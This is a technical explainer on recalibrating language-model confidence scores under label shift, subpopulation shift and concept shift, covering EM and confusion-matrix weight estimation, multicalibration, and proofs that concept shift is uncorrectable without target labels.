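Accuracy is 80% on both positive and negative reviews. In a source with equal numbers of each, 90% of the high-scoring answers and 70% of the low-scoring ones are correct. If 90% of the target reviews are positive, overall accuracy is still 80%, so k = 1 and the odds rule changes nothing. But only 52% of the low-scoring answers are now correct, because most of them are for positive reviews, where low-scoring answers are much less likely to be correct than they are for negative reviews.

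The constant for correctness is safe to use if the scores of correct answers have the same distribution in every class, and the scores of wrong answers do too. Otherwise the developer should use the class weights.

### Free-form answers to harder questions

Open-ended questions have no fixed set of classes, so the correction can only use the base rate of correct answers. It assumes that a harder set of questions changes the share of wrong answers, but not the distribution of confidence scores within the right answers or within the wrong ones. This is doubtful, because a correct answer to a hard question will often have a lower score than a correct answer to an easy one.

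The assumption fails in the first section's example, where model B moved to harder questions and its accuracy fell from 62% to 45%, but the old Platt map was still right. Adjusting for this fall would multiply the odds by about 0.50 and turn the map's correct outputs of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75 into 0.25, 0.43 and 0.60.

Harder questions might instead lower accuracy without affecting the scores. This isn't label shift either, unless the scores were already uninformative. Under label shift, the extra wrong answers have the same score distribution as other wrong answers, so the overall score distribution must change by a definite amount. Label shift in correctness therefore lies between a score that fully reflects the added difficulty and one that ignores it.

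The usual causal argument for label shift doesn't apply when the label is correctness. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, motivate label shift with medical diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. Correctness doesn't cause a question or its score, but difficulty influences both correctness and the score. Lipton and colleagues warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the input and the label.

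The assumption is more plausible for a model that judges other models' answers. If a test set gains more wrong answers of the same kind, the distribution of the judge's scores should stay the same among right answers and among wrong answers. Afrin and Shihab create such a shift from real judge records by lowering the share of correct answers by 0.25 without changing the inputs within each outcome. They use this constructed shift to test correction methods when the cause is known, so it is not evidence that natural changes in accuracy take this form.

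### Estimating class shares from a confusion matrix

Sometimes the new base rate is available from an outside source, such as public-health statistics. Otherwise the developer has to estimate it from unlabelled target data. One method, which Lipton and colleagues trace to epidemiology in the 1960s, uses the classifier's known pattern of mistakes.

Suppose 10% of patients in the source have a disease, and a classifier flags 90% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Under label shift, these two rates are the same in the target. If the classifier flags 48% of the target's patients, the share q who are sick must satisfy

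0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.48

so q = 0.4. The weights are 0.4/0.1 = 4 for sick patients and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for healthy ones, and the odds of disease rise sixfold for every patient.

With more classes, the developer takes the following steps:

1. On labelled source data that the classifier did not train on, measure the confusion matrix M, whose entry M_ij is the share of examples that have predicted class i and true class j.
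2. On unlabelled target data, measure the vector μ, whose entry μ_i is the share of examples with predicted class i.
3. Solve Mw = μ for the vector of class weights w.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow, provided that label shift holds, every class in the target also occurs in the source, and the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible as long as the classifier flags sick and healthy patients at different rates. The classifier can be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated.

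A poor classifier does make the estimate noisier. In the example, an error of one percentage point in the share of flagged patients moves q by 1/0.7, or about 1.4 points. If the classifier flagged 60% of sick patients and 50% of healthy ones, the same error would move q by 10 points. The general error bound has the same feature: the squared error of the weights is at most proportional to

(1/σ²)·(‖w‖²·ln n / n + K·ln m / m)

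for n labelled source examples, m unlabelled target examples and K classes, where σ measures how far the matrix is from being non-invertible.

Sampling noise can produce negative weights. For example, if the classifier flagged only 15% of a small target sample, the equation would give q = −0.07. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. When the classifier never predicts some rare class, they suggest using its average probabilities instead of its predicted classes, or merging classes it cannot tell apart.

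### The EM method

In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method that uses the full probabilities instead of only the predicted classes. It is an application of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the parameters that depend on them. Here the hidden quantities are the target's true classes:

1. Start with the source's class shares as the guess for the target.
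2. Correct each target input's class probabilities with the formula above, using weights equal to the guessed shares divided by the source shares.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the target inputs. The averages are the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

For the table of scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, with correctness as the class, the first guess for accuracy is 0.80. The second guess is the average score in the target, 0.78. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 0.78 and averaging again gives a third guess of 0.76. The guesses keep falling until they settle at the true value of 0.50. They fall slowly because these scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones.

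EM's final estimate is the set of class shares that makes the target's inputs most probable. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove that this likelihood is concave in the shares, so EM can't get stuck at a merely local optimum. But the likelihood is correct only if the classifier's probabilities are correct for the source. If they are too high for one class, the excess can appear in EM's estimate as a shift.

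Temperature scaling often leaves this kind of bias, because it has no parameter that can raise or lower a particular class. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add an offset b_j for each class, and call the method bias-corrected temperature scaling:

g_j(p) = exp(ln p_j / T + b_j) / Σ_i exp(ln p_i / T + b_i)

where p is the vector of class probabilities. With two classes this is Platt scaling. The developer fits it on labelled source data before running EM.

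They also measure the source's class shares by the classifier's average prediction for each class instead of by counting labels. If the two differ, EM that starts from the label counts will estimate a shift even when there is none. The average prediction can also stand in for the source shares when a language model never trained on the task and so has no training shares. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, call this average the model's implicit prior. They caution that EM with an implicit prior may not converge to the right shares if the model is miscalibrated, although in their simulation it stayed far closer to them than no correction did.

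Calibration decides which estimation method is better. Alexandari and colleagues simulated shifts by drawing random class shares for CIFAR-10 and measured the mean squared error of the estimated weights. These are the medians for the most extreme shifts, with 8,000 examples each from source and target:

| Calibration before estimation | EM | Confusion matrix (with probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 |
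| Temperature scaling | 0.0069 | 0.0009 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |

Without calibration, EM was almost nine times worse than the confusion-matrix method, and temperature scaling hardly helped. With class offsets, EM was almost five times better. However, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a regularised version of the confusion-matrix method was more accurate than EM for mild shifts when samples were large.

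The same pattern appeared in retinal photographs. Alexandari and colleagues reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% in the source to 50% in the target. Correcting the predictions with EM raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points without calibration, 2.7 with temperature scaling and 4.6 with class offsets, when 1,500 examples were available for calibration.

### The kind of calibration that EM needs

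Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) explain these results in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. They prove that EM converges to the true weights if the classifier is canonically calibrated in the source and its confusion matrix, computed from its predicted probabilities, is invertible. Canonical calibration means that among inputs with the same full vector of predicted probabilities, each class occurs with its predicted probability.

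Calibrating each class separately is not enough. Garg and colleagues construct six equally common inputs and three equally common classes. Two of the inputs show the problem:

| Input | Predicted probabilities | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 |
| Second | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.0, 0.8, 0.2 |

The first class has a predicted probability of 0.1 only for these two inputs, and its true rate over them is also 0.1. Every other predicted value in the example also matches the true rate, so each class looks calibrated. But each predicted vector is wrong. When the target's shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the true weights are 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Even with unlimited data, EM gives 2.51, 0.24 and 0.25, which puts the first class's share at about 84% instead of 80%.

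A map fitted to top confidence guarantees even less than calibration of each class, so it doesn't make a multiclass model suitable for EM. With only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, these forms of calibration are equivalent because one probability determines the other. EM for correctness therefore needs only a calibrated map, provided that correctness satisfies the label shift assumption.

Garg and colleagues also show that the confusion-matrix method has a built-in calibration step, which in effect replaces each prediction with the true class frequencies among source inputs with the same predicted class. These frequencies are canonically calibrated by construction, so the method can work even with a bad classifier, but they are the same for a barely positive review and an obviously positive one. Garg and colleagues attribute the method's larger errors to this loss of information. In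 their experiments on synthetic data, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, EM with bias-corrected calibration had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than the confusion-matrix method.

Full canonical calibration is hard to guarantee when there are many classes, because few source examples share the same vector of probabilities. Podkopaev and Ramdas call the resulting gap between theory and practice somewhat circular. A newer method by Zhang and colleagues first estimates the class shares from the most confident predictions, then adds the remaining inputs one at a time in order of confidence, correcting each prediction with the shares estimated so far. Instead of full calibration, it requires only that the top class be right after each correction. It gave better estimates than EM on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, but the classifier must be accurate enough that almost all of its confident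 predictions are correct.

### A guarantee for binned probabilities

Estimated weights and a finite source sample both introduce errors, and Podkopaev and Ramdas bound their combined effect for binning. Under label shift, the correction formula holds for a whole bin of predictions as well as for a single input. The developer measures the class frequencies in each bin of the source, multiplies them by the estimated weights ŵ and rescales them to add up to one. The total error over the classes in a bin is then at most

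2κ × (total error of the bin's source frequencies) + 2·max|ŵ − w| / w_min

where w_min is the smallest nonzero weight and κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest nonzero one.

The theorem needs no assumption about the classifier, but its bound can be weak. When accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the weights are 2.5 for wrong answers and 0.625 for correct ones, so κ = 4 and the bound multiplies source errors by 8. With ten bins of 1,000 labelled answers each, every bin's estimated rate on the source data is guaranteed to be within about 0.055 of the true rate, with 90% confidence. After the shift, the guarantee is only that it is within about 0.44, even if the weights are known perfectly. The actual error is much smaller, because the odds formula with k = 1/4 magnifies a small error at most fourfold, and by that much only for scores close to 1.

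In a simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas drew two classes from overlapping Gaussian distributions. The classes were equally common in the source but made up 20% and 80% of the target. This shift multiplies the odds of the more common class by four, so an input with a 0.5 probability of belonging to that class in the source has a 0.8 probability in the target. Binning was clearly miscalibrated without a correction, but it was nearly perfectly calibrated with weights estimated from a confusion matrix, which gave almost the same results as the true weights.

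Label shift should be easier to handle than covariate shift, because the developer estimates one weight per class instead of one for every possible input. Researchers are still studying the uncertainty in those weights, and *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives tighter confidence regions for them.

### Measuring calibration error without target labels

Class weights also make it possible to estimate how badly calibrated a model is on the target. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, in *LaSCal* (2024), use the identity

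P_target(Y=y | z) = w_y·P_source(z, Y=y) / P_target(z)

where z is the predicted probability of class y. Labelled source data give the numerator, apart from the weight, and unlabelled target data give the denominator. In the table with correctness as the class, 36% of all source answers are correct and have a score of 0.9. Multiplying by the weight of 0.625 gives 22.5%, and 32.5% of the target's answers have that score, so the estimated rate is 0.69. The average gap between such rates and the predictions estimates the calibration error. The LaSCal method then chooses the temperature that makes this estimate as small as possible.

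Popordanoska and colleagues tested the estimate on microscope images of lymph nodes, where the task is to detect tumours. The source had five negative images for every positive one, and the researchers varied the target from that ratio to four positives for every negative. The estimate followed the true calibration error closely across this range, though it varied more under larger shifts. It was least accurate with 1,000 examples, where it tended to be too high, and they say about 4,000 are enough. The estimate is also less reliable when some classes are rare in the source, because the weights for those classes are unreliable.

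They then compared calibration methods on photographs, Amazon reviews rated one to five stars, and camera-trap pictures of wildlife. Classes were unbalanced in the source data and equally common in the target data. The table shows calibration error summed over classes, multiplied by 100, and averaged over four models. This error squares the gaps between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so it penalises large gaps more.

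| Dataset | Uncalibrated | Source temperature | EM with class offsets | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.62 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.47 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.19 | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| Camera traps | 19.36 | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

LaSCal always improved on a temperature fitted to the source, but EM with class offsets was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and the Amazon reviews. An exact correction for label shift reweights the classes, which a temperature cannot do, so LaSCal can only approximate it with the best temperature. Its advantage is that it never changes the predicted class.

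The large gain on CIFAR-100 warrants some caution. Popordanoska and colleagues report that LaSCal produced a much higher temperature there than related methods did, and they suspect the optimisation process is the cause. A very high temperature pushes all 100 probabilities towards 0.01. If each class makes up 1% of the target images, these predictions are close to the base rate, so they are well calibrated but give little information about any particular image.

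### When label shift does not hold

The estimation methods attribute any change in the classifier's predictions to a change in class shares. In the disease example, suppose the share of sick patients stays at 10%, but a new scanner makes the classifier flag 40% of healthy patients instead of 20%. It now flags 0.09 + 0.36 = 45% of all patients. The confusion-matrix equation then estimates the share of sick patients as q = 0.36, and the correction multiplies the odds of disease by 5. For a flagged patient, this raises the probability of disease from 0.33, its value in the source, to 0.71. The true probability has fallen to 0.20 because more of the flags are false alarms, so the old map's 0.33 is much closer than the corrected value.

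Conversely, if answers become wrong more often but the distribution of scores stays the same, EM with a calibrated map detects no shift and leaves the map unchanged, no matter how far accuracy has fallen.

The correction can still help when its assumption is moderately violated. Popordanoska and colleagues repeated their tests with reviews from new users and pictures from new camera locations, so the inputs changed along with the class shares. LaSCal still had a lower calibration error than a temperature fitted on source data for all eight models.

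Lipton and colleagues propose a partial check that needs no target labels. If label shift holds, weighting the source examples by the estimated class weights should make their inputs resemble the target's, so a large remaining difference is evidence against label shift. The check has to use more information than the predicted class, because in the scanner example any share of flagged patients between 20% and 90% fits some value of q perfectly. With some target labels, a developer can also compare AUROC in the two settings, since label shift in correctness leaves it unchanged.

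## What happens when the proportions of groups change?

Label shift changes the proportions of the outcomes. Subpopulation shift changes the proportions of other groups, such as subjects, languages or countries, but not the distribution of data within each group.

Suppose the homework service from the first section has these results for every 100 questions from each group:

| Score | Schoolchildren | University students |
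|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 57 of 60 correct (95%) | 21 of 30 correct (70%) |
| 0.6 | 24 of 40 correct (60%) | 42 of 70 correct (60%) |

In the source, schoolchildren ask twice as many questions as students, and their questions score 0.9 twice as often, so they account for 80% of the questions with that score. At 0.9, the rate of correct answers is 0.95 for schoolchildren's questions and 0.70 for students', so the pooled rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. At 0.6, the rate is 0.60 for both groups. The scores are therefore calibrated, and the best map leaves them unchanged. If students later ask twice as many questions as schoolchildren, each group accounts for half of the questions at 0.9, and the pooled rate there falls to 0.825, while the rate at 0.6 stays at 0.60.

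In general, let r_j(s) = P(C=1 | S=s, G=j) be the reliability function of group j. The pooled reliability function is a weighted average of these:

P(C=1 | s) = Σ_j P(G=j | s)·r_j(s)

where the weights are the groups' shares of the answers with score s:

P(G=j | s) = P(G=j)·P(s | G=j) / Σ_i P(G=i)·P(s | G=i)

Subpopulation shift changes only the groups' overall shares, P(G=j). A map that was correct in the source therefore transfers at a given score if all groups have the same rate there, or if the mix of groups at that score stays the same. With two groups, these are the only cases in which it transfers, because the change in the pooled rate equals the change in one group's share at that score times the difference between the two groups' rates. With more groups, the map also transfers if the effects of the changing shares happen to cancel.

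The mix of groups at a given score rarely stays the same when the overall mix changes. In the example, the ratio of students to schoolchildren rises fourfold overall and at every score that both groups receive. The mix at a score stays the same only if every group that receives that score grows or shrinks by the same factor. Adult learners could therefore join the service without affecting the map at 0.9 if none of their questions scored 0.9.

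### The worst possible mixture

A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest terms. For a known list of groups, the error of the pooled map g at score s is therefore at most

max_j | g(s) − r_j(s) |

in every possible mixture, and a target that contains only the worst group reaches this bound. In the example, the bound at 0.9 is 0.20, the gap for students.

The same reasoning applies to calibration error, which averages over the scores. No mixture has a larger calibration error than the worst single group. The pooled map's error is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for schoolchildren and 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.06 for students, so it can't exceed 0.06 for any mixture of the two. A developer can calculate this bound without knowing the target's proportions, as long as the labelled source data include each answer's group. The pooled calibration error doesn't give this bound, since it is zero in this example,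 where the map's underconfidence for schoolchildren cancels its overconfidence for students.

### Groups with opposite errors

Language models can be overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models from 2024 and 2025 to answer several sets of questions and state their confidence. The table shows average confidence and accuracy for two of the models:

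| Question set | GPT-4o: confidence, accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Pro: confidence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 86%, 36% | 98%, 97% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93%, 85% | 99%, 85% |
| Science trivia | 92%, 97% | 95%, 98% |
| Reading questions from the SAT | 79%, 93% | 93%, 99% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 percentage points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on the reading questions. In a source with 22% puzzles and 78% reading questions, its average confidence and its accuracy would both be about 81%, so comparing them would reveal neither error. The puzzle results come from only 86 questions, but a 50-point gap is too large to be sampling noise.

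A single map can sometimes correct opposite errors. Michael and colleagues also asked the models to predict a person's age at death and to state the probability that the prediction was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the true probabilities from US life tables. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were overconfident at the one-year margin and underconfident at the 20-year margin, but their confidence rose as the task became easier. If each average is treated as a single score, a Platt map with a slope of about 2.3 would correct both.

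GPT-4o's errors on puzzles and reading questions are harder to correct. It was more confident on the puzzles, where it was much less accurate, and a map that rises with the score can't easily reverse that order. Gemini 2.5 Pro provides the clearest evidence that accuracy can differ between groups at similar scores. Its average confidence was 98% on the puzzles and 99% on the true-or-false questions, so most of its scores on both sets must have been close to 1, yet its accuracy differed by 12 points.

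Evidence on languages is less detailed. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measures confidence by an answer's wording instead of a number. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and the paper reports high overconfidence in every language tested. This suggests that calibration errors run in the same direction across languages, but a pooled map would still fail to transfer if the size of the errors varied between languages.

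### Visible and hidden groups

Subpopulation shift can look like covariate shift or concept shift, depending on whether the input identifies the group. If it does, P(C=1 | X) is the same in both settings, because it is the same within each group. The shift is then a special case of covariate shift, like the changed mix of question types A and B in the section on covariate shift.

Importance weighting can then correct the map as before, with one weight per group. For the homework service, the weights are 0.5 for schoolchildren and 2 for students.

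Suppose people ask an assistant which number to call in an emergency, without naming their country, and it answers "911". In one deployment, 80% of the users are in the United States, where this is right, and 20% are in Britain, where the number is 999. In another deployment, the proportions are reversed. The question and answer are identical in both, so the confidence score is too. But the answer is right for 80% of users in the first deployment and 20% in the second, so a map fitted in the first would be overconfident by 60 percentage points in the second.

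For an input x, the probability of a correct answer is

P(C=1 | x) = Σ_j P(G=j | x)·P(C=1 | x, G=j)

The last factor is 1 for American users and 0 for British ones in both deployments, but P(G=j | x), each country's share of the people who type this question, changes. For anyone who sees only inputs and correctness, this is concept shift, even though no emergency number has changed. Importance weights based on the input can't correct it, because every copy of the question gets the same weight.

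Partial clues to the user's country make the change smaller. Suppose American spelling is nine times as common among the American users as among the British ones, and British spelling is nine times as common among the British. By Bayes' rule, the answer "911" to a question in American spelling is right 97% of the time in the first deployment and 69% in the second. For a question in British spelling, the figures are 31% and 3%. Accuracy changes by 28 points for either spelling, compared with 60 points without the clue. Only a clue that identifies the user's country with certainty would eliminate the change.

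A developer can record each user's country and give it to the calibration map, even if the language model does not receive it. A developer who knows only the overall proportions, perhaps from billing records, can still correct the average rate at each score. To do this, the developer measures each country's reliability function and score distribution in the source and puts the new proportions into the mixture formula. Both methods use information that the inputs lack. Without such information, the developer faces concept shift, which no method can repair in general without target labels.

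### Calibrating each group separately

When the groups are known, a developer can guard against changes in their proportions by fitting a separate map for each group. If every map matches its group's reliability function, answers with an output of 0.8 are right 80% of the time in each group, and therefore in any mixture, so the developer doesn't need to know the target's proportions.

Fitting a separate map for each group leaves fewer labels per map. With 2,000 labelled answers in ten equal bins, each bin has 200, and an estimated rate near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03. If the developer first divides the answers among 20 equal groups, each bin has ten answers and the standard error rises to about 0.13, so part of the apparent difference between groups is noise.

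One compromise is to let the groups share information. Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, cluster inputs by their similarity in the model's internal representation and fit a map for each cluster, penalizing departures from the map fitted to all the data. A new input gets a mixture of the clusters' maps, weighted by how close it is to each cluster. On six tabular datasets and some image and text tasks, this method matched or improved on strong single maps, as measured by log loss and the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome).

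Training a model whose scores carry no information about the group makes calibration within every group impossible when accuracy differs between groups. If the scores have the same distribution in two groups, they have the same average. If they are also calibrated in both groups, each group's accuracy must equal that average, so the two accuracies can't differ. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) derives this conflict from known results on fairness and demonstrates it in experiments that predict outcomes for demographic groups. On the Adult dataset, removing group information from the model's representation increased the difference between two groups' average prediction errors from 0.02 to 0.23 and reduced AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79.

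### Multicalibration

Separate maps become impractical when there are many overlapping groups. For instance, twenty subjects, ten languages and three kinds of user make 600 combinations. Multicalibration instead requires calibration within each group on a list, even when one answer belongs to several of them. According to *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023), Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum proposed it as a fairness condition.

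Let p(X) be the predicted probability that an answer is correct, and let H be a class of functions that describe groups. In the simplest case, h(X) is 1 for inputs in the group and 0 for all others. Multicalibration requires

E[ h(X)·(C − p(X)) | p(X)=v ] = 0 for every h in H and every output v

The prediction must use more of the input than the score if two groups on the list have different rates at the same score.

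The usual algorithm alternates between looking for errors and correcting them:

1. Search the labelled data for a group and a range of outputs where the predictions are too high or too low on average.
2. Move the predictions there in the right direction.
3. Repeat until no average error exceeds a tolerance α.

Here each average runs over the whole population and counts answers outside the group as zero, so an error in a small group counts for less. The search always ends, because each correction reduces the mean squared error. For ordinary groups and a step of size α, the reduction is at least α². The mean squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/α² corrections, or 400 if α is 0.05. Deng and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument. They leave open how hard the search is, which depends on the class of groups.

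Calibration in every group on the list doesn't imply calibration in their intersections. Suppose four equally common kinds of question all have an output of 0.7, with these true rates:

| | Physics | History |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Schoolchildren | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The average rate is 0.7 for students, schoolchildren, physics and history, so the output is calibrated in all four groups. If students grow from half to three quarters of the users and the mix of subjects within each group stays the same, the overall rate remains 0.7. But if physics also grows from half to three quarters of the questions, independently of who asks them, students' physics questions make up 9/16 of all questions and the overall rate rises to 0.725. If the target contains only students' physics questions, the rate is 0.8.

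### Targets unknown in advance

The example suggests that a target is safe when its importance weight is a weighted sum of the groups on the list. When only the share of students grows, the weight is 1.5 for students and 0.5 for schoolchildren, which is such a sum. When the share of physics also grows independently, the weight is a product of two such factors, and no weighted sum of the listed groups equals it.

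Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, turn this idea into a guarantee for covariate shift. They assume that P(C | X) stays fixed and let the functions in H be possible importance weights. If w is the true weight and h is any function in H, then

| E_target[C − p(X)] |
= | E_source[w(X)·(C − p(X))] |
≤ | E_source[h(X)·(C − p(X))] | + E_source| w(X) − h(X) |

The first term on the last line is at most α, because the developer has already corrected the errors for every h in H. The second is the error of the best approximation to w in H. A single predictor fitted on the source therefore has a nearly correct average prediction for every target whose weight is close to some function in H. Kim and colleagues call this property universal adaptability. They prove that the predictor's error exceeds that of importance weighting designed for one particular target by at most α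 plus the approximation error.

This result concerns only the average outcome in the target, so a predictor could satisfy it while being too high at some outputs and too low at others. Calibration at each output requires full multicalibration, which takes the average separately at each output v. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that a predictor multicalibrated for a class containing w remains calibrated in the target. When h = w, multicalibration makes w and P(C=1 | X) uncorrelated at each output, which is the condition for transfer under covariate shift. Multicalibration establishes this in advance for every target whose w is in the class.

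Kim and colleagues tested their method on two US health surveys with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They used 20,050 adults from one survey to predict death within 15 years, and then estimated death rates in the other. The table gives the true rates in percent and the size of the errors in percentage points:

| Group | True rate in target | Source average | Importance weighting | Random forest | Multicalibrated forest |
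|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7 | 18.6 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 10.2 | 8.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

Multicalibration halved the random forest's overall error without using any target data during fitting. It helped most among young adults, where the forest's error was largest, but it made the estimate for the oldest group worse.

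In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues predicted whether people had voted, and artificially increased the difference between source and target. The choice of class affected the results. When they used decision trees to search for errors, the predictor performed well on shifts that had the form of a tree, but made considerable errors when the weights came from a logistic formula.

Ye and Li (2026) prove in *Multicalibration Boosting* that multicalibration itself can transfer. A predictor that is multicalibrated in the source for every product of a candidate importance weight and a group function remains approximately multicalibrated in the target for those groups. The extra error is proportional to the distance between the true weight and the nearest candidate. They also prove a version for several sources combined.

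They also identify which groups the algorithm eventually protects. In the limit, these are all the functions that sums of its corrections can approximate. For a fixed list of groups, these are only weighted sums of the groups, so the students' physics questions above would remain miscalibrated. Sums of decision trees can approximate far more functions. In simulations with complicated shifts, searching with trees reduced errors much more than using constant or linear corrections. Ye and Li recommend matching the search to the expected shift when it is known and using trees otherwise. They also find that more groups and finer output ranges can slightly increase overall prediction error, so they stop the algorithm early.

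### Groups that depend on the outcome

These guarantees all assume that P(C | X) is fixed, so they don't cover the emergency number. Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration by letting the group functions depend on the outcome as well as the input. The importance weight becomes P_target(x, c)/P_source(x, c), which can describe concept shift. If the predictor meets the multicalibration condition for these weights, it is calibrated in every corresponding target. If it meets the condition only approximately, with squared error at most α, refitting a calibration map on any of those targets could reduce the mean squared error by at most 2√α.

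Wu and colleagues also prove that this form of multicalibration is equivalent to invariance, meaning that the same function of the predictor's output is optimal in every setting. Invariance is closely related to the first section's condition for transfer, that each output must correspond to the same true rate everywhere.

A predictor that stays calibrated when group proportions change may have to discard useful information. Suppose the assistant gives the emergency number as "911" half of the time and "999" the other half, regardless of who asks. In the mostly American deployment, "911" is right 80% of the time and "999" is right 20% of the time. These rates are reversed in the mostly British deployment. The only predictor calibrated in both deployments gives each answer a probability of 0.5. It would also be calibrated in any mixture of the two, but it doesn't show which answer is more likely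 to be right.

If the class of functions is too rich, no predictor can satisfy the condition. The true probability P(C=1 | X) always satisfies it when groups are based only on inputs. But Wu and colleagues point out that if one of the functions is the outcome itself, the predictor would have to predict every outcome perfectly. The developer must therefore choose which concept shifts to guard against, and needs labelled data from several settings, or some other assumption, to describe them.

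### Unseen, hidden and small groups

A group that is missing from the source has no labels for fitting or checking a map. Suppose a developer fits a map for GPT-4o on the science and reading questions above. The model was underconfident on both, so the map would raise its confidence. That would make the error worse on the logic puzzles, where its confidence was already 50 points too high. The worst-case bound for the two known groups would not account for this error, because it covers only mixtures of those groups.

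Groups that the available data can't distinguish are also unprotected, even if they are common in the source. In one of Ye and Li's simulations, the outcome depended on two group variables that neither the original predictor nor the search for errors could use. Multicalibration left the groups' average errors almost unchanged with every search method tested. Clustering, as in the method of Lavi and colleagues, can find groups that nobody listed in advance, but only if the model's representation separates them.

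A multicalibration guarantee may be too weak to be useful for small groups. The tolerance α limits the group's average error multiplied by its share of the source, so the average error within the group can be as large as α divided by that share. With α = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for a group that makes up 20% of the source. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 1, which allows any error. A smaller α would strengthen the guarantee, but the developer would need more labels to detect such small errors.

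Dividing questions by subject doesn't guarantee useful groups either. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) measures how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers in 33 models, using 1,500 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The six domains used to group the questions were not cohesive groups of subjects, and individual models' profiles across them were only weakly consistent between two halves of the data. The study measures how well confidence ranks answers rather than calibration, but small samples would also make separate calibration maps unstable.

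## Why can no method repair concept shift without target labels?

Under concept shift, the same answer to the same input has a different probability of being right. Suppose a developer fits a calibration map in 2022, when NATO has 30 members. Asked how many countries belong to NATO, the model answers "30" with a score of 0.9, and the answer is right. Finland joins in April 2023, and the right answer becomes 31. The question, the model's answer and the score stay the same, so the map still gives a high probability to an answer that is now wrong.

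Unlabelled target data were enough to correct a map under covariate shift and label shift because each assumption specifies what stays the same between source and target. Assuming only concept shift does not constrain how target inputs relate to correctness. A short proof shows that no procedure can then guarantee calibration on the target, however much source data and unlabelled target data it uses.

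### Two targets with identical data

Afrin and Shihab prove this with two targets that look the same without labels:

1. In both targets, every example has the same input x and the same score s.
2. In target A, an answer is correct with probability 1/4. In target B, the probability is 3/4.
3. A procedure may use any amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data. These data are the same for A and B, so the procedure returns the same probability q for both.
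4. Every answer has the output q, so the calibration error is |q − 1/4| in A and |q − 3/4| in B.

The two errors cannot both be small, because

|q − 1/4| + |q − 3/4| ≥ 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2

At least one of the two errors is therefore 1/4 or more. The safest choice is q = 1/2, which gives an error of 1/4 in both targets.

With more extreme rates, the same argument works for any distribution of scores. Suppose every answer is wrong in target A and right in target B, and let g be the procedure's output, which may vary between answers. The true rate at every output is 0 in A, so the calibration error there is the average output, E[g]. In B the true rate is always 1, so the error is 1 − E[g]. The two errors add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The situations before and after Finland joined are such a pair for the NATO question.

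A version of this result also holds for intermediate accuracy rates. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and the average output, since overconfidence and underconfidence can partly cancel in the averages. Without target labels, a method gives the same average output on two targets with the same unlabelled data, so if their accuracies differ by d, its error is at least d/2 on one of them. In the previous section's example, the answer "911" was right for 80% of users in one deployment and 20% in the other, so any procedure that uses only the question, answer and score has an error of at least 0.3 in one of the two.

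The smallest calibration error that anyone can guarantee is half the range of accuracies that the developer's data and assumptions allow. Always reporting the midpoint of that range as the confidence achieves this limit, but a constant confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

### Why more data or a better model does not help

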